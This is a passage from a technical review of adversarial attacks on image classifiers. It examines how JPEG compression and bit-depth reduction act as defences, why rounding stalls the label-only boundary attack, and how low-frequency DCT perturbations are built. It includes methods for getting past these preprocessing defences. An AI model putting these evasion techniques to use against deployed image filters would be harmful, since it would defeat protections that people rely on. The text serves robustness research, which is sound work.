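|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u = 0** | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| **1** | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 29 | 30 | 28 |
| **2** | 7 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 29 | 35 | 28 |
| **3** | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 26 | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| **4** | 9 | 11 | 19 | 28 | 34 | 55 | 52 | 39 |
| **5** | 12 | 18 | 28 | 32 | 41 | 52 | 57 | 46 |
| **6** | 25 | 32 | 39 | 44 | 52 | 61 | 60 | 51 |
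| **7** | 36 | 46 | 48 | 49 | 56 | 50 | 52 | 50 |

JPEG at quality 75 rounds the average brightness of a block to the nearest grey level, because the block's first coefficient is 8 × (average − 128) and is stored in steps of 8. If the average is 100, the coefficient is −224, or exactly −28 steps, so the decoder recovers an average of 100. If an attacker brightens the whole block by 0.4 grey levels, the coefficient becomes −220.8, or −27.6 steps, which the encoder rounds to −28, and the change disappears. If the attacker brightens the block by 0.6 instead, the coefficient rounds to −27 steps and the decoded average is 101.

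Fine patterns must be much stronger to survive. Where the step is 61, a coefficient of 30 rounds to zero, while one of 31 rounds to 61. The DCT preserves L2 distance, so a coefficient of 30 corresponds to a typical change of 30/8, or about 3.8 grey levels, in each of the 64 pixels. A fine texture of that strength can vanish, whereas a uniform brightening of more than half a grey level can survive. JPEG's designers assigned the large steps to high frequencies because, as Das and colleagues note, these contribute less to what people perceive.

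In smooth parts of a photograph, most of the high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, which is the middle of a cell. JPEG therefore erases fine, weak perturbations more reliably than bit-depth reduction, since pixel values can lie anywhere in their cells. For a greyscale image, a JPEG cell is still a box, but its sides line up with the cosine patterns, and it is longer along fine patterns than along smooth ones. The lower resolution of the colour channels also removes fine colour detail, at any quality setting. JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, whereas the low-frequency boundary attack applies it to the whole image.

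### Smoothing, integer networks and rounded scores

A blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it. It also weakens fine static, and Xu, Evans and Qi group it with bit-depth reduction as "feature squeezing". But a blur has no cells, so a tiny change in the input produces a tiny change in the output. The same holds for a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood. Changes to pixels other than the median one may have no effect, but the output never changes by more than the largest change in the input.

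Smoothing and rounding also fail against different attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi tried a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero. Rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy only to between 7 and 10 per cent, because a large change to a pixel remains large after rounding. A 2-by-2 median filter raised it to between 85 and 88 per cent, because the filter could replace an altered pixel with one of its neighbours.

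Total variation minimisation is a more elaborate kind of smoothing. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, select about half the pixel values at random and look for the simplest image that agrees with them. If the mask $m$ is 1 for the selected values and 0 for the rest, the output is the image $z$ that minimises

$$\lVert m \odot (z - x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\text{TV}(z),$$

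where $\odot$ multiplies value by value and $\text{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns. The weight $\lambda$, which they set to 0.03, determines how strongly the method prefers a smooth image. For a fixed mask, $z$ generally changes gradually with $x$. Because the mask changes from one run to the next, however, an attacker can submit the same image twice and get two different labels. Neither bit-depth reduction nor JPEG has this randomness.

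In machine learning, "quantisation" more often means storing a network's weights and intermediate results as small integers, to save memory and time, than coarsely rounding the image. Quantising the network seems to offer little protection on its own. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), a gradient-based attack changed CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.05 of the pixel range, and the altered images misled both the full-precision network and its integer version.

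A service can also round the scores it reports, for instance to two decimal places. This hampers an attacker who estimates gradients from small changes in the scores. Rounding leaves the top label unchanged, so the boundary attack works as before.

### The rounding that every stored image undergoes

Most attacks compute in real numbers, so a pixel in the finished image may have a value of 117.38. An eight-bit file can hold only 117 or 118. Rounding to whole numbers changes the image slightly, which may be enough to restore the original label.

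In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner ran their optimisation in real numbers and rounded the pixel values at the end, which they expected to "slightly degrade" the result. They wrote that rounding rarely matters for a crude attack that shifts pixel values by a tenth of the range, but their own perturbations were too small for them to ignore it. They counted successes only after rounding, and where necessary repaired an image with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time.

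*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 methods for finding adversarial images. Of these, 34 worked in real numbers, and only five of those 34 accounted for rounding to eight-bit pixel values. The researchers then ran the published code of 20 tools and counted the successes before and after rounding. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half.

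| Attack | What it uses | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, an iterated FGSM with whole-number steps | gradients | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | gradients | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | gradients | 100% | 10% |
| GenAttack | scores | 100% | 91% |
| NES-PGD | scores | 100% | 53% |
| ZOO | scores | 58% | 6% |
| Boundary attack | labels | 100% | 28% |

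These runs used 100 ImageNet photographs, but the networks and settings differed, and Bu and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the tools. The figure for Carlini and Wagner's attack comes from the basic version, without the greedy search. On handwritten digits, the search raised the success rate of the rounded images from 23 to nearly 100 per cent, with almost no increase in MSE. So Carlini and Wagner were right that rounding does little damage, provided that the attacker repairs it. The repair uses the network's gradients, as does a later method in *DMS* (2024) for deciding whether to round each value up or down, so neither is available to an attacker who sees only labels.

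The boundary attack's result needs explaining, because rounding moves a value by at most half a grey level and the attack's perturbations were typically larger. After 5,000 iterations against VGG-19, the average MSE was 0.000019, a typical change of about 1.1 grey levels per value. When Bu and colleagues stopped the attack after 1,000 iterations, the typical change was 4.8 grey levels, yet only 51 per cent of the images were still adversarial after rounding.

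The effect of rounding depends on how far the image is from the decision boundary, and the boundary attack leaves it almost on the boundary. Rounding then acts like one of the attack's own small orthogonal steps and has about an even chance of moving the image to the wrong side, which agrees well with the 51 per cent. The figure after 5,000 iterations may be lower partly because the attack had by then changed many values by less than half a grey level. Rounding returns those values to their originals, so it systematically pulls the image back towards the original. In another test, Foolbox's version of BIM used binary search to move each finished image as close as it could to the boundary, which raised the share of successes lost to rounding from zero to 90 per cent.

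A larger perturbation can keep rounding from undoing an attack. Bu and colleagues made Carlini and Wagner's attack aim for a wider margin between the scores of the wrong class and the right one. After rounding, 99 per cent of the images still fooled the network. Their MSE was four times the original, but still far below what a person could see. The boundary attack cannot aim for such a margin because it has no access to the scores. When the researchers fixed its step sizes at one grey level and turned off the adaptation, 62 per cent of its images still fooled the network after rounding, but the average MSE rose to 0.016, sixteen times the usual threshold for success.

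A better solution is to round during the search. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for the robustness of classifiers, compared rounding once at the end with rounding at every iteration. It reports that black-box attacks, which cannot see inside the network, did better with rounding at every iteration, but it gives no figures for the difference. A likely reason is that a black-box attack that rounds before each query gets the label of an image that can exist as a file, so it never ends with an image it has not tested. Anyone attacking a service that accepts only ordinary image files has to round this way anyway. For attacks that use gradients, *ROBIC* rounded at the end. It compares four later black-box attacks in detail, but not the boundary attack.

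Eight-bit rounding does not remove the adversarial images that lie close to an original. Maho and colleagues measured the perturbation needed to halve a network's accuracy, using only images whose pixel values are whole numbers. For a standard ResNet-50 and an attack that uses gradients, this was a root-mean-square change of 0.10 grey levels. Since a whole-number change is at least one grey level, such an image differs from the original in at most one value in a hundred.

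### How rounding became a defence

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy observed in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) that nearly all photographs in image-recognition datasets had been JPEG-compressed. They reasoned that a network learns to behave sensibly on such images, but that its training does not constrain what it does on others. An adversarial perturbation probably moves a picture out of the set of JPEG images, and compressing it again might bring it back.

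They tested this on OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with JPEG at quality 75. FGSM changed every pixel value by 1, 5 or 10 grey levels, and the researchers computed the perturbation for the network without JPEG. In one example, a change of a single grey level turned an "agama", a kind of lizard, into a "rock crab" with 93 per cent confidence. After compression the network returned "agama" with 96 per cent confidence. Over the whole validation set, the clean images gave an accuracy of 58 per cent, and compression recovered part of what the attack had removed:

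| Change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 23% | 48% |
| 5 grey levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 grey levels | 9% | 17% |

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help as much. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy at one grey level fell to 7 per cent, lower than with no defence, so the benefit depends on where JPEG makes its changes.

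The researchers said they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed small perturbations, and suggested looking at the DCT of the adversarial images. The table of quantisation steps roughly explains it. If a perturbation of one grey level per pixel spreads evenly over the 64 patterns, it changes each coefficient by about 1. The smallest step at quality 75 is 5, so any coefficient that starts near zero rounds back to zero. A perturbation of 10 grey levels changes each coefficient by about 10, which is at least half a step for 25 of the 64 patterns, all at the smoother end. This estimate assumes an even spread, which a real FGSM perturbation may not have.

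A year later, Das and colleagues made JPEG into a more deliberate defence. They used FGSM and DeepFool to attack an unprotected network on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Stronger compression removed more of the perturbation, but beyond some point errors increased again, probably because the compression was damaging the pictures. To get around this, they retrained the network on compressed images at each of nine quality settings, from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine networks then classified the input at all nine settings, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label.

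On CIFAR-10, the vote raised accuracy from 29 to 80 per cent under FGSM and from 27 to 83 per cent under DeepFool. On the traffic signs, it raised accuracy from 41 to 73 per cent under FGSM and from 68 to 92 per cent under DeepFool. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly on both datasets. Compression may still have reduced clean accuracy, because a vote among several networks usually beats a single network, and that gain may have hidden the loss.

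DeepFool's success fell most sharply at quality 100, where JPEG hardly rounds the coefficients. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mostly alters the colour channels, whose resolution JPEG reduces at every setting. The whole-number rounding at the end of decompression could also explain the fall. In tests by Bu and colleagues, that rounding alone undid most of DeepFool's successes, though on a different network with larger images.

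Xu, Evans and Qi studied bit-depth reduction in the same year. They ran eleven gradient-based attacks against networks for three datasets, computing each perturbation as if no defence existed, and then rounded the perturbed images. They measured accuracy on 100 images per attack and averaged it over the attacks they could run.

| Dataset | Bits | Clean accuracy, before → after rounding | Accuracy under attack, before → after rounding |
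|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99.4% → 99.3% | 13.0% → 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.8% → 94.6% | 2.3% → 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 94.8% → 93.1% | 2.3% → 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 69.7% → 69.4% | 2.8% → 30.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 69.7% → 68.0% | 2.8% → 52.1% |

The gains varied widely around these averages. On ImageNet, rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy from 10 to 84 per cent against one form of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest possible perturbation. Against FGSM, accuracy rose only from 1 to 5 per cent, even though FGSM had changed each value by just two grey levels and the quantisation step was 17. This would be expected if the pixel values of photographs are spread evenly over their quantisation cells, because about two values in 17 would then jump by a full step, preserving the average change in the harmful direction. A minimal perturbation is easier to undo because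 it takes the image only just over the boundary, and the rounding error can push it back. On MNIST, where pixels start near black or white, 1-bit rounding raised accuracy under FGSM from 54 to 92 per cent, despite changes of 0.3 of the pixel range.

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed using rounding to detect adversarial images. They did not recommend it as a defence on its own, because an attacker who knew of 1-bit rounding could submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and rounding would turn it into any black-and-white image the attacker chose. Their system classifies each image with and without rounding, adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. With a combination of rounding and smoothing, this method caught 98 per cent of successful adversarial images on MNIST and about 85 per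 cent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of around 5 per cent.

Guo, Rana and colleagues then tested both kinds of rounding on ImageNet, using 3 bits and JPEG quality 75. They compared them with total variation minimisation, random cropping and rescaling, and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs. In their first experiment, the attackers had full access to a ResNet-50 but did not know that the images would be transformed. All five defences recovered some accuracy. Training the network on transformed images improved all of them greatly, as long as the attackers still targeted the original network.

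When attackers could target the retrained networks but still did not know the transformation, bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak defences. Cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting worked better, with up to half of the adversarial images classified correctly. The researchers attributed the difference largely to randomness, which bit-depth reduction and JPEG lack. Networks using the three stronger defences were less accurate on clean images, classifying between 65 and 70 per cent correctly, against 76 per cent for an undefended ResNet-50.

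In all four studies, the attackers computed their perturbations without rounding, and the defender applied it afterwards. The defence's good results therefore come from attacks that did not account for rounding. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an attack designed for 1-bit rounding succeeded on every MNIST image tested, though with larger perturbations. The boundary attack is not designed for rounding, but it queries the whole pipeline, so any image it accepts has already fooled the network after quantisation. The defender cannot undo that by applying the same transformation again.

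## Why quantised inputs stall the boundary attack

Rounding can keep the boundary attack from getting close to the original image, although it cannot restore the original label of an image that the attack has accepted. Guo and colleagues briefly argued in the first version of their paper, in 2018, that transformations such as JPEG compression "quantize the decision boundary", so that small changes to the image no longer affect the label. The boundary attack needs a fairly smooth boundary, so it stops making progress.

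### The argument, premise by premise

A single query returns very little information, so the attack is guided by the share of guesses that succeed. Near a smooth boundary, this share changes gradually with step length. The rule for adjusting $\delta$ depends on this gradual change, because it treats a share near 50 per cent as a sign that the boundary is flat. Brendel and colleagues observe that the boundary typically becomes flatter as the attack approaches the original image.

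Quantisation rounds all the inputs in a cell to the same value, so a step of any length can change the classifier's output only if it crosses into another cell. The decision boundary can therefore run only along cell walls. Under bit-depth reduction, these walls meet at right angles, which turns a smooth boundary into a staircase. A smooth boundary looks flatter at smaller scales, but the staircase's corners remain sharp at any scale. The attack's steps also shrink in proportion to the distance from the original image while the cells stay the same size, so the mismatch gets worse as the attack advances.

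At small $\delta$, the noise changes each pixel value only slightly, so rounding discards most of the changes and enlarges the few that cross a threshold to a full quantisation step. If the label depends mainly on which values happen to cross, the attack can no longer use it to find directions that lead along the boundary towards the original image.

When values are spread evenly between thresholds, rounding preserves the average change and concentrates it in a few large jumps, so Guo and colleagues' statement that rounding eliminates the effect of small changes is too strong. The explanation for the stall therefore depends on how the attack responds to these jumps, which is easiest to follow with very few pixels.

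### An image with two pixels

Suppose an image has two grey pixels, with values from 0 to 255, and the network returns the wrong label whenever the two values it receives add up to 280 or more. The original image is (100, 100). Without rounding, the decision boundary is the line where the values add up to 280, and the nearest adversarial image is (140, 140), 56.6 grey levels away.

With 3-bit rounding in front of the network, values between 91.1 and 127.5 become 109.3, those between 127.5 and 163.9 become 145.7, and those between 163.9 and 200.4 become 182.1. The network receives the original image as (109.3, 109.3), which adds up to 218.6. Raising one pixel by one level brings the sum to 255, which is still too low, but a second one-level rise in either pixel brings it to 291.4, which is enough. The attacker can therefore push both pixels past 127.5, or push one past 163.9 and leave the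 other unchanged. The nearest adversarial image is now at the corner (127.5, 127.5), only 38.9 grey levels away.

If the attack starts at (190, 115), it is 91.2 grey levels from the original. With $\delta$ = 0.01, an orthogonal step is 0.9 grey levels long and the nearest threshold is 10 levels away, so every short step succeeds. The attack therefore lengthens both kinds of step and moves almost straight towards the original image. The attacker learns nothing about the boundary from these queries, but this does not yet hinder the attack. The same thing happens well inside the adversarial region of an unprotected classifier.

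After the first pixel reaches its threshold at 163.9, the attack can still move along the threshold for a while, because orthogonal steps that lower the second pixel raise the first and make room for a contraction. It stalls at (163.9, 100), where the circle around the original image just touches the threshold. From there, a short orthogonal step in either direction, or a contraction of any size, lowers the first pixel below the threshold and restores the original label.

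If the image lies very slightly past the threshold, tiny steps still succeed, so the attack keeps shrinking $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ to find them. With its default settings, Foolbox treats the attack as converged after 29 reductions of $\varepsilon$. The final image is 63.9 grey levels from the original, 64 per cent further than the corner that the attack never found. On the unprotected classifier, the attack would have moved from the same start down the diagonal to the true minimum at 56.6.

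A longer step would have prevented the stall. If the image moves upwards around the circle by 25.5 degrees, the second pixel passes 127.5 while the first is still above it, and the attack can then reach the corner. This requires a $\delta$ of about 0.48. The adaptive rule instead reduces $\delta$ after every failure, on the assumption that the step was too long.

The two-pixel example makes the attack unrealistically easy to trap, because it allows only two sideways directions. A full-size picture offers far more ways around a corner, but it also has thousands of values close to a threshold at any moment, which causes a different difficulty.

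### The same argument at full size

The following illustrative calculation assumes a current image at the usual success threshold, an MSE of 0.001, where a typical value differs from the original by 8.1 grey levels. An orthogonal step with $\delta$ = 0.01 then changes a typical value by 0.08 grey levels, and one with $\delta$ = 0.2 changes it by 1.6.

For JPEG, we assume a grey image, to avoid the complications of the colour channels, and ignore the final rounding to whole numbers. The DCT preserves length, so the noise changes a typical coefficient by the same 0.08 or 1.6. The quantisation steps at quality 75 run from 5 to 61, so a coefficient in the middle of its cell has to move by at least 2.5 before the decoded image changes. At $\delta$ = 0.01, this is 31 times the typical change, so in practice the decoded image stays the same. At $\delta$ = 0.2, on average about one coefficient changes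 its quantised value in every two 64-coefficient blocks, and it nearly always belongs to a smooth pattern.

Many coefficients of a photograph do not start in the middle of a cell. If the coefficients were spread evenly between their thresholds, about 0.4 per cent of them would change at $\delta$ = 0.01, each by a full quantisation step. A photograph falls between this case and the one where every coefficient starts in the middle of its cell, because the coefficients near the middle are mainly those of its fine patterns.

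Reducing the bit depth to 3 bits erases less but distorts more. We assume that the 150,528 values of a colour image are spread evenly between thresholds, which are 36.4 grey levels apart.

| | $\delta$ = 0.01 | $\delta$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change per value before rounding | 0.08 levels | 1.6 levels |
| Share of values that cross a threshold | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Number of values that jump by 36.4 levels | about 270 | about 5,300 |
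| Typical error that rounding adds to the change | 1.5 levels | 6.7 levels |
| Error relative to the change before rounding | 19 times | 4 times |

To obtain the error, split the change that the network receives into two parts: the change $a$ that the attack made to a value, and a remainder that depends on where the value lay between its thresholds. For moves shorter than the quantisation step $\Delta$, the mean square of the jumps is $\Delta$ times the average size of $a$. Since the jumps equal $a$ on average, the remainder has a typical size of

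$$\sqrt{\Delta\,\overline{|a|} - \overline{a^2}} .$$

If the network responds roughly in proportion to small changes, then at $\delta = 0.01$ the label depends about 19 times more strongly on which values lay near a threshold than on the direction the attack tried. The attack therefore accepts such a guess mostly by luck, and a second step of the same size reverses roughly three in ten of the threshold crossings that the first step caused. Progress towards a better direction has to come from the small part of the change that the attack intended.

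Shortening the step makes the ratio worse, since the error shrinks only with the square root of $\delta$. If $\delta$ falls below about 0.00004, a typical guess moves no value across any threshold, so the network receives the same image and the guess succeeds. With a success rate near 100 per cent, the attack then lengthens its steps again, although it has learned nothing about the boundary. On a smooth classifier, a success rate of 50 per cent at a short step would show that the boundary is flat, but with quantised inputs no short step provides that evidence.

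This calculation predicts slow progress more than a complete halt. It also suggests that longer orthogonal steps should work better on rounded inputs, and that smoothing the image without rounding it should hinder the attack much less than rounding does. Experiments can test both predictions.

### The results on ResNet-50

Guo and colleagues' first version has results that bear on both expectations. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs and averaged the success rates over 1,000 images. The pipeline applied either no transformation, JPEG compression at quality 75, reduction to 3 bits, or smoothing by total variation minimisation. Each attack began with random noise and a ten-step binary search along the line between the noise and the original image. The table gives the average MSE of the pixel-noise attack after 4,000 iterations.

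| Transformation | $\delta$ = 0.01 | $\delta$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00179 | 0.00221 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.0190 | 0.00831 |
| 3 bits per value | 0.0197 | 0.00855 |
| Total variation minimisation | 0.00342 | 0.00284 |

With the usual $\delta$ of 0.01, JPEG and bit-depth reduction both left the MSE more than ten times as high as on the undefended network. A typical value still differed from the original by about 35 grey levels, compared with 11 without a defence. The two results are close even though the transformations round an image very differently. This may be because the attack had barely moved from where the binary search left it, in which case both figures would mainly reflect the starting distance.

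The longer step reduced the MSE by 56 per cent under JPEG and by 57 per cent at 3 bits, but increased it by 23 per cent on the undefended network, as the explanation predicts. The recovery was only partial, since the attack with $\delta$ = 0.2 still ended with nearly four times as high an MSE on rounded inputs as on unrounded ones.

The two columns may differ in more than step length. For the pixel-noise attack, Guo and colleagues describe $\delta = 0.01$ as a starting value that then adapts. In the low-frequency version they fix $\delta$ at 0.2, and presumably they fixed it here too. The improvement could therefore come partly from switching off an adaptive rule that was shrinking the steps. Either explanation fits the account above, because on rounded inputs the rule shrinks the steps after failures, which makes them less informative. Fixing $\delta$ also removes the separate test of the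 orthogonal step, which halves the number of queries per iteration. If the second column was run that way, it used about 4,000 queries instead of 8,000.

Total variation minimisation hindered the attack far less, raising the MSE by a factor of 1.9 at $\delta$ = 0.01 and 1.3 at $\delta$ = 0.2. Like JPEG, it removes fine noise, but it has no rounding thresholds. This suggests that rounding is the main cause, because if the loss of fine noise were the whole problem, total variation minimisation should hinder the attack about as much as JPEG does.

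Guo and colleagues' comparison does not settle the question, because they did not match the transformations for strength. Total variation minimisation with their weight of 0.03 may have altered the pictures less. If their version also sampled pixels at random, the attack may have kept some images that were adversarial only for one particular sample, which would make the attack look more successful than it was. A cleaner test would compare rounding with a deterministic smoothing filter that changes clean photographs by the same MSE.

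The two versions of the paper describe the defences' effect differently. The first reports that they reduced the attack's success rate from about 60 per cent to below 30 per cent. The second, from 2019, drops total variation minimisation, allows 30,000 queries and states that the pixel-noise attack "fails to make any progress" against JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Both statements can be true, because the second version plots an average over 1,000 images, and a flat average can hide a minority of successes. On some photographs, the first binary search may already have ended close to the original. The attack therefore stalls on average, but not in every run.

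### Evidence from other experiments

Sitawarin and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis for preprocessing more broadly. Many preprocessing steps map neighbouring images to the same output, so an attack that explores the neighbourhood of its current image wastes queries on differences that never reach the network. The researchers found that an attack's best settings depend strongly on the preprocessing, which agrees with the effect of $\delta$ in Guo and colleagues' table. They therefore tuned each attack separately before comparing results.

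Their figures also show that differences the pipeline ignores do not always stall an attack. When the pipeline shrank pictures from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping one pixel from each small block, the boundary attack's average L2 distance on a ResNet-18 rose from 4.6 to 21.2, a factor of 4.6, which is almost exactly 1,024 divided by 224. The attack had spread its perturbation over all the pixels, including the roughly 95 per cent that the pipeline discarded, but the perturbation per pixel value was as small as before. Rounding does not change the number of pixels, so perturbing discarded pixels cannot explain a tenfold increase in MSE.

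To handle quantisation, Sitawarin and colleagues change how attacks such as HopSkipJump use labels to estimate the boundary's direction. The modified attack rounds each input before querying the classifier, then pairs the label with the perturbation left after rounding instead of the one it originally drew. This addresses the problem in the last premise of Guo and colleagues' argument, that the label no longer corresponds to the noise.

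Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, independently tested the boundary attack on rounded inputs. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an Inception-v3 network, with and without JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction. They ran the boundary attack and a second label-only method, the evolutionary attack, both with default settings. Their distance measure was equivalent to MSE, and for one set of results they used the same threshold of 0.001 as Guo and colleagues. The experiment is therefore directly comparable with Guo and colleagues' in feedback and distance, although the network was different.

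Both transformations improved accuracy under attack. Dong and colleagues present the decision-based results only as curves, and say that such transformations generally help slightly but sometimes help much more against query-based attacks. This supports the direction of Guo and colleagues' finding more than its size. Bit-depth reduction also started at a disadvantage, because it lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 78.0 to 61.8 per cent, while JPEG lowered it only to 77.3 per cent.

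In most cases, two defences that change the image at random held up better than the two forms of rounding, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable outputs of a randomised classifier. Rounding is not random, but it makes the output depend on tiny, accidental differences in the input's position, which can have a similar effect on a search that never submits exactly the same image twice.

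The benchmark's score-based results help narrow down the cause. On CIFAR-10, NES, SPSA and NAttack reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-protected network to 2.1, 2.1 and 0 per cent respectively. These attacks used the network's scores and were allowed up to 20,000 queries and a change of up to 8 grey levels per value. NES explores with pixel noise of only about 0.26 grey levels, yet JPEG did not stop it. By contrast, NES left accuracy at 79.7 per cent against a network that adds random noise internally.

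When the attacker sees scores, small pixel noise can carry enough information through JPEG compression to guide an attack. NES adds up the measured responses to a hundred random perturbations and their opposites before each step. Rounding roughly preserves average changes, so many of the rounding errors cancel out. The boundary attack decides whether to keep a guess after one or two labels, without averaging. This suggests that rounding stalls the boundary attack because each decision depends on so few labels, not because the noise disappears completely.

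*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) appears at first to contradict Guo and colleagues. Its QuEry Attack keeps a population of altered images, combines and mutates them, and selects those that lower the correct class's score relative to the other classes' scores. Lapid and colleagues tested it against an Inception-v3 network on 200 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, changing no value by more than 6 grey levels.

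| Transformation | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 276 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.5% | 311 |
| 3 bits per value | 99.5% | 145 |

Bit-depth reduction did not slow this attack, and the distance limit does not explain the difference from the boundary attack. If no value changes by more than 6 grey levels, the MSE cannot exceed 0.00055, well below Guo and colleagues' threshold. So almost every photograph in this test had a close adversarial image despite the rounding.

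QuEry Attack, however, uses the network's raw scores for every image, so it can compare two failed guesses and keep the better one. Its changes are also large and coordinated. It starts with vertical stripes at the full permitted strength, then adds uniform squares that at first cover a tenth of the picture. At 3 bits, a shift of 6 grey levels moves about one value in six across a threshold, if the values are evenly spread. Within a square, all the values in a colour channel shift in the same direction.

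Lapid and colleagues credit QuEry Attack's success against these transformations to its gradient-free design. That alone cannot explain it, because the boundary attack uses no gradients either. The scores and the larger, coordinated changes are more plausible reasons, but the experiment does not separate their effects. A version of QuEry Attack that received only labels would show how much the scores contribute.

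More recent work offers little evidence on how the pixel-noise attack fares against rounded inputs. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) compares its own method with RayS and ADBA, two later label-only attacks, on CIFAR-10 networks protected by JPEG or bit-depth reduction. It appears to have generated the adversarial images first and applied the defences afterwards. Its success rate of 65.4 per cent under JPEG therefore measures how often finished images still fool the network after compression, as the studies of 2016 and 2017 did, not whether a search stalls when every query passes through the defence.

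*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compresses the image before perturbing it with gradient-based attacks, so JPEG never rounds the perturbation. Its results cannot be compared with those of an attacker who sees only labels and whose every query goes through the compressor.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attribute the boundary attack's low query efficiency to its blind search. They build on RayS and ADBA, which do not take small random steps. Instead, these attacks change all values by the same amount, up or down, and reverse the sign for large groups of values at once. At an MSE of 0.001, each reversal moves every value in the group by about 16 grey levels. With 3-bit rounding and evenly spread values, 44 per cent of the group would cross a rounding threshold, compared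 with 0.2 per cent for the boundary attack's usual step. If this section's account is right, rounding should hinder these attacks much less, as long as they query the rounded pipeline throughout the search.

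## Low-frequency perturbations and why classifiers react to them

The boundary attack works with any random pattern the attacker can rescale, including the smooth, low-frequency patterns Guo and colleagues used. These patterns help only if classifiers react more strongly to them than to pixel noise of the same size. ImageNet networks generally do, but researchers disagree about how far this extends to other data and training methods.

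### The cosine transform of a whole image

Guo and colleagues apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to the whole picture at once, not block by block as JPEG does. Let $X$ be one colour channel of a square image with $d$ pixels on each side, so $d$ = 224 for a typical ImageNet network. (The total number of pixel values is still $N$.) The coefficients are

$$V_{jk} = c_j c_k \sum_{p,q=0}^{d-1} X_{pq}\cos\frac{(2p+1)j\pi}{2d}\cos\frac{(2q+1)k\pi}{2d},$$

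where $p$ and $q$ number the rows and columns of pixels from 0, $c_0 = \sqrt{1/d}$ and all the other $c$s are $\sqrt{2/d}$. The inverse transform (IDCT) adds up the cosine patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient:

$$X_{pq} = \sum_{j,k=0}^{d-1} c_j c_k V_{jk}\cos\frac{(2p+1)j\pi}{2d}\cos\frac{(2q+1)k\pi}{2d}.$$

The indices $j$ and $k$ run from 0 to $d-1$ and give the number of half-waves in a pattern along the height and width of the image. The pattern is uniform when $j = k = 0$, and fades from light at the top to dark at the bottom when $j = 1$ and $k = 0$. When both indices are 223, it is a checkerboard that changes sign at almost every pixel. Like the block version, this transform preserves L2 distance.

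The frequency ratio $r$ is the fraction of the frequencies in each direction, starting from the lowest, that a perturbation may use. The attacker draws low-frequency noise as follows.

1. Draw a random number for every coefficient whose indices are both below $rd$.
2. Set all the other coefficients to zero.
3. Apply the inverse transform to get a pattern of pixel values.
4. Repeat this independently for the red, green and blue channels.

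At $r = 1/8$, each channel has 28 × 28 free coefficients, so the search has 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352 dimensions instead of 150,528. The finest pattern has 27 half-waves across 224 pixels, so it goes from light to dark over about 8 pixels. If the coefficients have mean zero and equal variance, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of about 0.97, while pixels 8 apart in a row are nearly uncorrelated. The perturbation looks like soft-edged blotches of colour. At $r = 1/32$ the blotches are larger, and the finest pattern goes from light to dark over about 37 pixels.

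Only the perturbation is smooth. The attacker adds it to a picture that keeps all its own fine detail.

### Random noise and optimised perturbations on ResNet-50

Guo and colleagues first checked how often random noise alone changes a standard ResNet-50's label. They compared ordinary pixel noise with low-frequency noise at several values of $r$ and a range of noise strengths, measured by MSE. At equal MSE, low-frequency noise changed the label far more often. The area under the curve of success rate against MSE was largest at about $r = 1/8$. Too few of the random directions were adversarial at larger $r$, and some images had no adversarial directions at all when $r$ was very small. They concluded that an attacker should tune $r$ for each dataset or even each image.

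The paper describes the random coefficients in this experiment as uniform between 0 and 1, so none would be negative. All the cosine patterns are positive in the top left corner of the image, so with positive coefficients they would add up there. On average, three quarters of the noise's squared length would go into one fixed pattern concentrated in that corner. If the researchers used the values as described, the test is weaker evidence about typical low-frequency noise than it appears. The boundary attack avoids this problem because its coefficients are normally distributed with mean zero.

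Frequent label changes under strong noise do not guarantee that a restricted search can find small perturbations. Guo and colleagues therefore ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack with the perturbation confined to low frequencies. The attack adjusts the free coefficients $v$ to minimise

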